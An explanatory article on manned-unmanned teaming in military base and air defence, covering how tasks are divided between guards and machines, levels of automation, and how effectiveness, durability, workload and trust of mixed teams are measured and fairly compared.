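# Manned-unmanned teaming in military protection: how the division of tasks between people and machines is evaluated

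## Human-only, machine-only and mixed teams in military protection

Manned-unmanned teaming (MUM-T) is the military practice of having people and uncrewed vehicles, or people and software agents, work on one mission. The standard example is the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that flies ahead of a piloted one to scout, jam enemy radar or draw fire. In *Battlefield Applications for Human-Machine Teaming*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank, Nurkin and Siegel (2023) argue for a wider definition, because most interactions between people and military AI involve programs that sort images, flag threats or suggest a weapon, rather than vehicles.

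A protection mission is meant to keep people, places or equipment from harm. Guards watch the perimeter of a base, escorts protect convoys and ships, infantry hold a trench, and air-defence crews shoot down aircraft, missiles and drones before they reach their targets. Most of the time there is no attack, and the attacker chooses when one comes. Defenders can make two kinds of mistake, missing a real attack or firing on a friend.

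A commander can staff a protection mission with a human-only, machine-only or mixed team. A human-only team works without autonomous systems, while a machine-only team acts without human involvement during the task. A mixed team combines people and machines. Its performance depends on task allocation, meaning which functions (detect, identify, decide, act) are assigned to people, machines or both.

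The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* uses interdependence to distinguish a mixed team from a soldier with equipment. Team members need each other to finish a common task, and each has some freedom in how it does its part. An infantryman's helmet, gun and map are tools, even though he relies on them. A search dog or a drone comes much closer to being a team member when it covers ground the rescuers cannot reach and its findings change where they dig.

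### Why armed forces want the comparison

The most obvious reason to use machines in military protection is to reduce casualties. A machine at the fence or at the head of a convoy is exposed to the first shot instead of a person. Nurkin and Siegel count operator survival among the main benefits of teaming, but they warn that teaming reduces the risk without eliminating it. They also caution that even a drone commanders are willing to lose may cost several million dollars, including its payload.

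People are also scarce. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, more than four people can cover at forty hours each, and a large base has many posts. If a machine could cover some of those shifts, the guards could do other work.

Some attacks come too fast, or too many at once, for people to handle. The National Research Council (1951), in a report for American air-traffic planners, describes a flight experiment in which researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots, then let them see their instruments. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls. A missile flying at 700 metres a second covers more than a kilometre in that time. In a 2012 directive, the US Department of Defense allowed weapons that pick and engage their own targets under human supervision, for the local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or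 saturation attacks". It did not allow those weapons to select people as targets.

Interest has since moved from single weapons to whole organisations. In the autumn of 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later its planners set near-term deadlines for settling its details (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

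### One alarm, three teams

Suppose something shakes the perimeter fence of an air base at night. A vibration sensor on the fence trips and turns on a light in the guardroom. Human-only, machine-only and mixed teams would all use this same sensor, which is a simple switch with practically no autonomy.

In a human-only team, the guard at the desk telephones the nearest tower, and the sentry there looks along the wire with binoculars and sees movement (detection). Two soldiers drive out and see by torchlight that it is a man with wire cutters, not a fox (identification). Their sergeant decides over the radio that they should arrest him (decision), and they do (response). This takes minutes and leaves another stretch of fence without its patrol. If foxes caused the first four alarms of the night, the soldiers may not hurry to the fifth.

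A machine-only team could respond to a sensor alarm in well under a minute. A program points a thermal camera toward the sensor, detects a warm shape and labels it a person. It then applies a rule, written by people months earlier, that classifies anyone in that strip at that hour without a friendly radio tag as an intruder. A robot vehicle drives to the spot, shines a light on the man and orders him through a loudspeaker to stop. No person takes part between the alarm and the response, so nobody would notice if the man were an electrician whose tag had a flat battery.

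In a mixed team, the same program might find the shape, track it and propose a label, while the guard looks at the picture. She sees a man in overalls with a toolbox, checks the work log and decides to send a patrol to talk to him. A drone keeps him in view until the patrol arrives. Alternatively, the program could decide and the guard confirm afterwards, or the guard could search the camera feed herself and leave only the pursuit to the machine. Because mixed teams can divide tasks in such different ways, a finding that one beat a human-only team means little unless one knows which division the researchers tested.

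### Remotely operated machines

A soldier at a screen two kilometres away may drive a robot vehicle, look through its camera, and aim and fire its machine gun. A person then carries out every step after the alarm, so in a comparison of teams the vehicle counts as remotely operated, not machine-only. A reporter visiting the base might well write that robots alone were guarding it, because only the machine is at the fence. Many accounts of "robots alone" holding ground turn out to describe this arrangement.

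The distinction determines which of the military's hoped-for benefits a successful result supports. Remote operation can reduce casualties because it takes the soldier out of the line of fire. The soldier is still needed on duty, though, and a vehicle that needs a driver, a gunner and someone to change the batteries may require more people than the sentry it replaced. Remote operation also does not make the soldier react faster, and it adds a radio link that the enemy can jam.

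Cutting the link is also the simplest way to tell a remotely operated machine, which will stop, drive home or wait, from an autonomous one, which will carry on. The 2012 directive used the same criterion. It required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform, which engages only targets an operator has chosen, must not start choosing new ones when it loses communications.

Under the 2023 revision of the directive, an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) notes that this includes systems supervised by an operator, so a weapon can be autonomous in the Pentagon's sense and still belong to a mixed team. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that American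 policy does not require a person in the loop for each shot, although officials often cite such a rule. The directive calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. This looser standard is relevant to the wider demand for meaningful human control, under which people keep real, informed influence over the use of force and responsibility for it.

Engineers often define "autonomy" differently. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (Hagos, El Alami and Rawat, 2024) reserves the term for systems that learn, adapt and cope with the unforeseen, and calls systems that follow pre-programmed rules "automation". By that definition, a ship's gun that fires at anything fast and inbound is automation, although the directive classes it as an autonomous weapon. In July 2026, with a further revision pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't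 Need an Overhaul* described the labels as "routinely conflated". When a report calls a system autonomous, it is safer to ask who chose the target and who could have stopped the shot than to rely on the label.

### Supervisory control and the levels of automation

Supervisory control lies between a soldier steering a machine's every movement and a machine that operates without anyone. The operator sets the goals and watches while automation carries out the details. If something looks wrong, the operator works out why and steps in. For example, a guard uses supervisory control when telling a drone to follow a man instead of steering it by joystick.

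The usual yardstick for how much she has handed over comes from the sea floor. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying how people should control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and they laid out the design options as a scale. The original table ran to three pages. Later writers boiled it down to ten lines, roughly these:

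| Level | Who decides and who acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything. |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options. |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few. |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option. |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves. |
| 6 | The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts. |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person. |
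| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked. |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if it so decides. |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts, and ignores the person. |

Levels 5 and 6 matter most for protection. At level 5, management by consent, the machine proposes an action and carries it out only after a person approves. At level 6, management by exception, the machine acts unless a person stops it in time. Crews of air-defence systems such as the American Patriot missile battery can work either way.

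Management by consent and management by exception differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If radar detects twenty small drones a kilometre from the fence, approaching at 100 kilometres an hour, they will arrive in 36 seconds. Under management by consent, the guard has less than two seconds to approve shooting at each drone, and any she does not reach in time gets through. Under management by exception, the program shoots at all twenty unless she intervenes, and she has the same time to notice that one of them belongs to the base. Overloading the operator therefore tends to let attackers in under consent and to cause friendly fire under exception. The distinction can also blur, because an operator with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, may approve everything on the screen.

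A single level of automation cannot adequately describe a whole system, because its functions can be automated to different degrees. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, distinguish four such functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. The mixed team at the fence automates much of the first two and little of the third. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, studied intermediate levels. Designers had long assigned each task to either the person or the machine, and intermediate levels were expected to keep the operator involved enough to maintain her situation awareness, that is, her knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next.

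### The Fitts list

Designers cannot tell from any of these scales which level to choose. The oldest rule for choosing comes from the same 1951 report as the pilots' reaction times. Ten psychologists wrote the report, edited by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, to help plan the future of American air-traffic control. Early in it, they asked what people do better than machines and what machines do better, and their answer is known as the Fitts list.

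| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding fast, with great and smooth force |
| Perceiving patterns | Repeating routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| Remembering for years and recalling what is relevant | Deducing and computing |
| Reasoning from cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
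| Exercising judgment | |

Read literally, the list is an instruction to give each function to whichever partner does it better. This fits the mixed team at the fence fairly well. The machine keeps the routine watch and gets to the spot quickly, while the guard recognises an electrician and judges what to do about him.

The list fits detection less well. The psychologists put detection in the human column, noting that the human eye can pick out the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night. A few pages earlier, they had warned that people make poor monitors because they grow bored and inattentive during long stretches of inactivity, and some fall asleep. Both points apply to a sentry at two in the morning, but the list includes only the eye's sensitivity. They recommended giving people active work and having machines check them for dangerous mistakes, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

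Fitts and his colleagues hedged their list from the start, since nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, concede that some of its entries no longer hold. By the time they wrote, machine learning had given computers a form of reasoning from cases, and computers could beat people at recognising faces under some conditions. A designer who uses the list today has to update its comparison of human and machine abilities first, then adjust it for fog, camouflage and an enemy who is trying to fool the camera. More recently, Mol, Prendergast and colleagues (2025), in *Fitts' List Revisited*, studied the division of functions between a person and a robot that share one physical task.

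### What the list leaves out

The main objection to the list would hold even if its columns were perfectly updated. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* ("MABA-MABA" stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), argue that the list treats automation as substitution, as if a designer could move one task from a person to a machine and leave the rest of the job unchanged. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines.

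A guard at the air base might once have watched the cameras all night and learned, after some months, which gate rattled in the wind and when the cleaners left. A program now does the watching and alerts her only when its confidence is low. Her job is harder than before, even though the program has taken over the dull part, because she has only seconds to understand a scene she has not been following, and her sense of a normal night fades from lack of use. Her workload, the share of her limited mental capacity that the task takes up, may be close to nothing for three hours and then more than she can manage.

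Fitts himself saw a related paradox. If engineers can describe a task exactly, they can in principle build a machine to do it, so a strict reading of the list leaves people only the tasks that nobody has yet described exactly. By 1962 he was calling his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list against its critics. They read it as a theory that explains what designers generally automate, not as a recipe for engineers to follow. They note that the 1951 report had already raised most of the later criticisms, including that pilots who rely on the autopilot can lose their skill. They in turn criticise theories of how people and machines complement each other for rarely offering guidance on whether to automate a given function and for being hard to disprove.

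That last point has some force, because someone who has to equip an air base next year needs a first guess, and the list supplies one. But a theory that explains what designers usually automate cannot show that the result protects the base. If Dekker and Woods are right about the remaining work, nobody can predict how a mixed team will perform by adding up separate tables of human and machine strengths. The National Academies committee takes the same view of teams in general, holding that a team's performance is not the sum of its members' individual performances. Testing the camera program and the guard separately, on a thousand images each, therefore does not show how well they work together.

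A more constructive reply keeps the steps of the task but has designers ask, at each one, what each partner could contribute and what it would need from the other to do so. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) calls for methods that go beyond "who does what" to cooperation and ethics, and analysing interdependence in this way is one of them. The paper also cites a review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocating functions means exploring the trade-offs between different ways of dividing the work.

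Neither the program, which can detect people in the dark, nor the guard, who knows about the electrician, can reliably identify him alone. The program therefore has to show her the picture and how confident it is in its label. She needs a way to tell it that he is one of theirs, and it then has to call off the robot. For the response, the drone needs the patrol's location, and the patrol has to be able to predict where the drone will go. Engineers can build these requirements into the system and evaluators can test them, for instance by hiding the confidence figure from half the guards and counting the mistakes in each group. This partly answers the complaint that such theories are hard to prove wrong. The committee also cites research by Johnson and colleagues which found that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable.

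Some researchers would drop the word "team". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that it misleads users about what they are getting, and that "supertools" or "active appliances" would make it clearer that the person is in charge. The committee kept the word because it draws attention to coordination and mutual back-up, but said it does not imply that the partners have equal authority or responsibility.

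The two sides disagree less on substance than their dispute over the name suggests. The committee accepts that people should be in charge, and it does not assume that a mixed team will outperform people or machines alone. It expects a mixed team to do better only where people can understand and predict the AI system's behaviour, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions from its output, and control it in time. A guard who has four seconds to veto a shot but needs ten to understand the situation cannot control the system in time, however good her judgment and the camera are.

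## How effectiveness, durability and workload are measured

The most direct measure of whether a camera program has helped an air base's guards is the share of intruders they stop. For an air-defence crew, it is the share of missiles and drones. Real attacks are rare, so evaluators mostly have to stage them, and they can seldom stage many. If a team stops all ten intruders in an exercise, its true success rate could still be as low as 74 percent, because a team with that rate would stop ten in a row about one time in twenty.

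The share also counts every miss alike. A crew that shoots down 18 of 20 drones has stopped 90 percent of them, whether the other two hit an empty car park or the fuel store. Evaluators can correct for this by listing what the base has to keep, such as aircraft, fuel and people, and counting what was lost in the attack. But losses also depend on the attacker's aim, so a poor crew may lose nothing against an even weaker attacker. Neither figure includes what the defenders used up. If the crew fired 40 interceptors at those 20 drones, it may have none left for the next wave.

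Response time depends on when the clock starts, so it is less exact than it looks. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues, 2020), a US Army Research Laboratory study, pairs of cadets operated a simulated armed robot vehicle on a gunnery range. The researchers used recordings of the crews' speech to measure the time from first noticing a target to the first shot and the first hit. On the first target, the crews averaged 38 seconds to fire and 49 to hit. If a crew took a minute to notice the target, this measure would not count that minute. At the air base, the clock should start when the man touches the fence, which the evaluators know to the second if they sent him. They should also report the slowest responses, because nine responses of thirty seconds and one of four minutes still average less than a minute.

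Even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones when intruders are rare. Suppose the camera program flags 95 percent of intruders and 1 percent of harmless events. With 200 harmless events a night, such as foxes, cleaners and gusts of wind, and one real intruder a month, it raises about sixty false alarms for every real one. Guards who have learned this will respond more slowly. Evaluators therefore need both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, since anyone can raise the detection rate by making the program more sensitive and accepting more false alarms.

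Hits on friendly forces are the rarest outcome and often the most serious. A crew that hits no friendly aircraft in 100 test engagements could still have a true rate of almost 3 percent. If the exercise includes no friendly aircraft, or no harmless person such as an electrician near the fence, a score of zero is not evidence that the crew can avoid hitting them.

### Durability

All of these figures describe one attack or one night. Durability concerns the weeks that follow, and its simplest part is endurance, the time a team can keep going before it has to stop. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, a briefing from the US Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), define a team's endurance as its collective ability to proceed with a task under stress. Availability adds the interruptions:

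availability = time on task ÷ total time

A robot that patrols for six hours and then charges for two has an availability of 6 ÷ 8, or 75 percent. Endurance and availability are easy to confuse. A Ukrainian ground robot reportedly held a position for 45 days, which is a measure of endurance. Calculating its availability would also require knowing how many hours it spent away from the position.

Availability measures only presence, so it counts a sleeping sentry or a camera with mud on its lens as on task. It also does not show when the gaps occur. A robot with 90 percent availability is missing for 2.4 hours a day, which could mean 144 one-minute gaps or one long gap that an attacker can learn to expect.

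A mixed team that needs its robot, radio link and operator at the same time is available less often than any one of them. If the robot works 90 percent of the time, the radio link works 95 percent and the operator is at the desk 98 percent, the team is available about 84 percent of the time (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98). This figure assumes that the failures are independent, but jamming breaks that assumption because an enemy who jams the link will do so during the attack.

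Survivability is the chance that a person or machine comes through a given threat. Small risks add up quickly here too. A robot with a 90 percent chance of surviving each night has less than an even chance of lasting a week. Losing it may matter little to a commander with many spares, so evaluators need to assess the machine's survival separately from whether the protection it provides continues.

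People and machines also lose performance in different ways. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. Cooley and Oswalt (2024), in *Employing Manned and Autonomous Machines*, list not tiring as a distinct advantage of machines, whose performance should not fall as long as all systems work and the vehicle has fuel. At the front, a robot's endurance depends mostly on meeting those conditions. It needs charged batteries, ammunition, spare parts and an unjammed radio link, and the people who supply the first three get tired. A robot may also fail without warning, while a sentry usually tires over hours and his sergeant can see it happening.

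Evaluators can test a team's durability by deliberately disrupting its work. The National Academies report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) describes a method by Gorman and colleagues, who measure the human and machine parts of a simulated system before, during and after a disturbance. At the air base, evaluators might cut the drone's link for ten minutes in the middle of a staged intrusion. If the team had been detecting nine intruders in ten, they would record how far that rate fell, how long it took to recover and whether it recovered fully. They could then repeat the test with the link working and the guard called away from her desk. A team loses some of its performance if the guard can pick up binoculars or the program can raise the alarm in the tower, but nearly all of it if everything goes through one screen. The National Academies committee thought such methods promising but in need of more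 development and validation.

### Workload ratings

Evaluators compare workload because it limits what the people in a team can take on, including fan-out, the estimated number of machines one operator can supervise. Most measure it by asking operators, and the standard questionnaire is the Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, which Sandra Hart and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center developed in the 1980s. After a task, the operator rates six sources of load from 0 to 100. She also compares the sources in all fifteen possible pairs, picking the one in each pair that contributed more to her workload. The number of times she picks a source, from 0 to 5, is its weight. Under the procedure in NASA's manual, the evaluator then multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the products and divides by 15.

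A guard who has just dealt with three alarms at once might answer like this:

| Source of load | Rating | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 15 | 990 |

Her score is 990 ÷ 15 = 66. Many researchers skip the comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, known as the raw TLX. *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) notes that they justify this by citing the time it saves and studies in which weighted and unweighted scores agreed closely. This guard's raw score is 52, which is 14 points lower than her weighted score. More than half of that difference comes from physical demand, which she thought irrelevant but which the plain average counts equally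 with the other five ratings.

In *Weight watchers*, Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) point out that anyone who makes the fifteen comparisons without contradicting herself always ends up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The top source gets a third of the total weight however important it is, and the bottom one gets none. An operator who finds two sources equally important can give them equal weight only by contradicting herself. Virtanen and colleagues accept the raw version only where the sources are known to matter about equally, and recommend other ways of weighting. In one of these, Swing, the operator gives the most important source 100 points and each of the others anything from 0 to 100, with ties allowed. If the guard gave 100 each to mental demand and time pressure, 50 to effort, 25 each to frustration and performance and nothing to physical demand, her score would be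 67.5.

The choice of method can move a score by fifteen points, so a raw score from one trial should not be compared with a weighted score from another. The questionnaire also doesn't measure fatigue, which matters for sentries. An earlier version had nine scales, including one for fatigue, which NASA dropped because it proved irrelevant to workload. That may be right for an hour-long test flight, but a guard in the eleventh hour of her shift can have a low TLX score and still hardly be able to keep her eyes open.

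Roscoe's *Inflight Assessment of Workload Using Pilot Ratings and Heart Rate* describes a quicker scale that test pilots at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford, England, helped develop. The pilot answers up to three questions: whether it was possible to complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether the workload was satisfactory without reduction. The answers lead to one of four groups of ratings, and the pilot chooses a rating within that group based on how much spare capacity was left.

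| Rating | Where the questions lead | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Satisfactory | Enough for all desirable additional tasks |
| 4–6 | Tolerable, but too high to be satisfactory | From not quite enough to little |
| 7–9 | Task possible, workload not tolerable | From very little to none |
| 10 | Task abandoned | The pilot could not apply enough effort |

The Bedford scale takes seconds to use, so it suits operators who cannot stop to fill in a form. Roscoe cautions that the steps between ratings are unequal, so averages need care, and that a 6 from one pilot is not comparable with a 6 from another. The method works best when the pilot is flying by hand, and ratings are less valuable when the pilot is only monitoring. This is a serious drawback for protection missions, where automation turns more and more of the work into monitoring.

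A single rating also hides peaks in workload during a task. In *Beyond Bedford; Development of a Two-Dimensional Pilot Workload Rating Scale*, Ridgway, Shattock and Hare (2018) of the British defence company QinetiQ found no existing scale comprehensive enough for their purpose. They wanted to record both a pilot's greatest effort and how long it lasted. A guard can probably tolerate a rating of 8 for twenty seconds, but the base needs a second guard if it lasts an hour.

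### Secondary tasks and body signals

Evaluators can measure workload without relying on opinion by giving the operator a secondary task. For example, a guard watching a fence might also press a button whenever a tone sounds, at irregular intervals. If her response time rises from a fifth of a second to a full second when a third alarm comes in, the main task has taken up capacity that she had to spare before. Performance on the main task can hide this difference, because a guard with plenty of spare capacity and one at her limit may both catch the intruder. A National Academies comparison of methods describes secondary tasks as sensitive and good at diagnosing the source of load, but also as intrusive and unpopular with users. The method is mostly used in simulators, since nobody would ask a crew to do an extra task during a real attack.

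Body signals can indicate workload without the operator having to answer questions. Heart rate tends to rise with effort, and the time between beats tends to vary less. Sweat makes the skin conduct electricity better, pupils widen, and electrodes on the scalp pick up changes in brain activity. Because these signals are continuous, they can show when the load rose, unlike a questionnaire at the end of the mission.

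In *The Psychometrics Of Mental Workload*, Matthews, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2015) had 150 people watch for threats and changes in a simulation of an uncrewed ground vehicle to test whether these measures rise and fall together. Many individual measures responded to the difficulty of the task, but they did not agree well with one another, and the researchers concluded that general workload is poorly defined. *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, an analysis by Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber (2014), found several separate factors, each tied to one response system, and no common factor behind them. These results make it hard to reduce an operator's workload to a single number, because a heart monitor and a questionnaire may both work properly and still rank two operators in opposite order.

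In the Army Research Laboratory's gunnery study, self-reports and body signals gave conflicting results about workload. The cadet who fired the robot's weapon reported more mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration than the cadet who drove it. But the driver had a higher heart rate throughout and a higher skin response during training, which Schaefer and colleagues interpreted as a sign that the driver was more alert and more burdened. A judgment about which cadet needed more help from automation would therefore have depended on the measure used.

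Even a single kind of signal can be hard to interpret. Roscoe reports that heart rate and ratings agreed poorly in about one pilot in five, perhaps because heart rate does not track arousal well in those people. *Heart Rate Variability and Body Motion as Digital Biomarkers of Task Workload* reports a study of 72 US Air Force clinicians on simulated medical flights. The heart measures clearly separated rest from work, but only one, based on the differences between successive heartbeats, tracked the mental demand and time pressure that the clinicians reported, and it did so modestly. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* describes an experiment with the video game Pong in which players' pupils were widest at moderate difficulty, so a narrower pupil could mean that the game was too easy or too hard.

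The ratings are no safer a standard for judging the signals. In a later paper, Matthews and others suggest that workload scales may measure how operators see themselves, which is only loosely related to how their brains process the task. Evaluators do best to choose the measure that fits their decision and to compare each guard's own results under the different arrangements. Roscoe likewise advises evaluators using heart rate to treat each pilot as his own control unless the trial includes many pilots.

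### Why very low workload is a risk

Roscoe describes evidence that performance follows an upside-down U, improving as arousal rises to a moderate level and declining beyond it. Something similar seems to hold for the demands of the task, so reducing a workload that is already low would make the operator perform worse. Designers still usually present a fall in workload as a benefit of automation, and workload scales reinforce this view. On the Bedford scale, for example, the best rating, 1, stands for "workload insignificant".

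A guard whose program does all the watching has little to do for most of the night. Her NASA-TLX workload score at six in the morning might be 15, which looks much better than the 66 from a busy night. But a score that low could mean either that she was comfortably in control or that she had stopped paying attention.

Evaluators can distinguish a rested operator from a bored one by staging an intrusion without warning late in a quiet shift and measuring how long the operator takes to understand it. They can also test situation awareness by freezing the screen and asking the operator what is near the fence, a test that a bored operator fails even if she feels rested. Either test takes a whole night to produce one data point, which may be why short exercises with many targets are much more common. Those exercises mostly measure how operators perform under high workload.

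### Performance in proportion to effort

A designer may also raise workload on purpose. Mullins and Fiore (2025), in *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, argue that a system which makes people work harder is not a bad one if the extra work pays off. A target-recognition aid, for instance, might leave a gunner no more accurate and busier than before, yet free him from constant watching so that he can tell the others what he sees. They therefore score performance and workload together. The idea goes back to a measure that Paas and Van Merriënboer proposed in 1993 for comparing methods of teaching, usually written as

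E = (z<sub>P</sub> − z<sub>W</sub>) ÷ √2

Here z<sub>P</sub> and z<sub>W</sub> are standardised scores for performance and workload. Each is the crew's score minus the average of all crews, divided by the standard deviation. A positive E means that the crew performed better than its workload would suggest. Dividing by √2 makes E the crew's distance from the diagonal on which the two scores are equal, when workload is plotted on one axis and performance on the other. Mullins and Fiore leave out the √2 and use the plain difference, which changes the size of the scores but not their sign or order.

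Suppose guard crews stop 80 percent of intruders on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and report an average workload of 60, with a standard deviation of 12. Crew A stops 90 percent at a workload of 66. Its standardised scores are +1 for performance and +0.5 for workload, so E = 0.5 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.35. Crew B stops 70 percent at a workload of 36. Its scores are −1 and −2, so E = 1 ÷ 1.41, or about 0.71. Crew B's efficiency score is twice Crew A's, although it lets through three times as many intruders.

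For a protection mission this is a serious flaw. The formula lets a low workload offset missed intruders, and it rewards workloads so low that guards react slowly. Once the base has set a minimum level of protection and rejected every crew below it, the formula can help choose between arrangements that protect the base equally well. The performance measure must also suit the mission. Mullins and Fiore used mission duration in their study of 28 US soldiers, whose efficiency rose with an automated decision aid. Duration is a sensible measure for vehicle crews who have to fight their way across country, but not for a guard force, because its mission lasts until morning regardless of how well it performs.

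They also removed the TLX question about performance before calculating workload, arguing that it measures something other than load. Removing it also prevents a crew's opinion of its own performance from counting on both sides of the subtraction.

### Measuring the team

None of this measures how the guard and the program work together, and neither does testing each of them separately. IDA's framework is based on the view that mission results alone will not expose a team's weaknesses either. Wojton and colleagues describe a drone that searches a collapsed building, a ground robot that pulls survivors out and a medic who treats them. The team might save everyone in a test because the survivors happened to lie where the drone looked first. To find out whether it would do so again, evaluators have to examine how the drone chose where to look, what it passed to the robot, and how the medic's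 priorities reached the two machines.

The framework sorts measures into capability, interaction and performance, and applies all three to the people, the machines and the team as a whole.

| Category | What it covers | Examples at team level |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What the team can do before the test begins | Clear roles, compatible knowledge of the mission, flow of information |
| Interaction | How the members work together during the test | Shared situation awareness, trust, interventions, transfer of workload, endurance |
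| Performance | What results | Success or failure, timeliness, efficiency, robustness of decisions |

Robustness here means that the team's decisions work well on average and are also safe enough across a wide range of situations. For some of the other measures, neither a higher nor a lower value is always better. Wojton and colleagues cite research in which performance first rose and then fell as teammates intervened more often in each other's work. A guard who never overrules the program may be failing to check it, but if she overrules it every few minutes, it may be saving her little work.

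The framework is mainly useful as a checklist that keeps evaluators from testing only what is easy to count. They still have to choose among dozens of measures, some much harder to assess than others, and trust is the best example. Cooley and Oswalt propose inferring it from behaviour, at three levels. At the lowest, a person notes what the machine reports without checking it. At the next, she acts on the report without checking it, and at the highest she lets the machine act for both of them. Evaluators can track this with an eye tracker and a stopwatch, since a person who looks for herself or hesitates trusts the machine less.

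The method has the advantage of not relying on self-reports. But it scores accepting the machine's output without checking as full trust, and automation bias produces the same behaviour. To tell the two apart, evaluators have to make the machine wrong some of the time. A guard with well-placed trust checks more often in fog, where the program makes more mistakes, than on a clear night.

The Army Research Laboratory measures trust and cohesion, the extent to which a crew holds together as a group, in many ways at once. Schaefer and colleagues combined questionnaires on trust, stress and readiness with gunnery scores, recorded speech, facial expressions filmed by a webcam, and heart and skin signals from a wristband. They argue that each source misses something. Gunnery scores did not differ between an exercise that showed each target for 100 seconds and one that showed it for 50, but mental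 demand, as rated in the questionnaires, fell from 44 to 35.

Some of the results are weaker than the case for collecting them. The researchers took positive correlations on the readiness questionnaire as a sign of cohesion, but the correlations they list are between answers to different questions by cadets in the same role. They show that cadets who felt confident in the weapon also tended to trust the team, not that partners agreed with each other. Crews that hit targets faster in the second exercise reported more trust in the weapon's automation, with a correlation of −0.63 between hit time and trust. With twelve crews, this cannot show whether trust improved their speed or success increased their trust. The researchers also trained an algorithm to tell from wristband data whether a cadet was engaging a target. Its best version was right 63 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing,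 and relied on the movement of the gunner's wrist.

The study is explicitly exploratory, and its measures are still some way from being reliable enough for a commander to use. But demand for such measures is growing. *Team Metrics* (2024), a paper for a NATO meeting on meaningful human control, calls for measures of coordination and readiness that cover people and machines together, partly to ensure adequate human oversight.

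### What makes a comparison fair

Even good measures can give a misleading result if the teams did not compete on equal terms. The teams should first be matched on staff or budget. A base that replaces four of its twelve guards with a robot, three drone operators and two technicians has thirteen people on the job, and the mixed team should do better for that reason alone. The unit of comparison matters as much for equipment. Cooley and Oswalt put the price of the most expensive current military drones at about $30 million and that of an F-35 fighter at about $80 million, so 24 drones can be bought for the price of nine fighters. Testing one drone against one fighter would ignore the larger number of drones that the same budget buys. Purchase prices also leave out crews, communications and replacements for aircraft that are shot down.

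Training is harder to equalise because crews have had little time to practise on a new system. The cadets in the Army's gunnery study had five minutes of instruction and 55 minutes with the system in total, while a conventional crew trains for six months. Their average scores were in the low sixties, and a crew needs 70 to qualify on an engagement. Schaefer and colleagues call this promising, and it may be, but a retired master gunner commanded every crew, the range was simulated, and no conventional crew fired on the same course. The result shows that novices can operate the robot quickly under expert direction. It is not known how a mixed crew with six months of practice would compare with a conventional one.

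Practice during the trial can also distort the results. Every crew did the 100-second exercise first and the 50-second exercise second, so the researchers could not separate the effect of having less time from the effect of practice. Evaluators avoid this by having half the teams start with each arrangement.

The teams should also face the same threat, but the attackers do not have to follow the same script each time. If they repeat a plan written for a human-only guard force, they will never jam a radio link, and the robots will look more durable than they are. It is fairer to give the attackers the same people, equipment and time against each team, tell them what defences they will face, and let them choose how to get in.

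Evaluators most easily forget the baseline, which means testing each partner alone. Suppose the guard alone stops 14 of 20 intruders, the program alone stops 18, and the two together stop 17. The mixed team does better than the guard but slightly worse than the program, although a difference of one intruder in twenty could easily be luck. A trial that never ran the program alone could not make the second comparison. Which partner is better may also depend on the measure. If the program stopped 18 intruders but also mistakenly arrested five electricians, the guard might be the better partner, so the base has to decide before the trial how many mistaken arrests it would accept for one more intruder stopped.

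## Evidence from calculation, simulation and wargames

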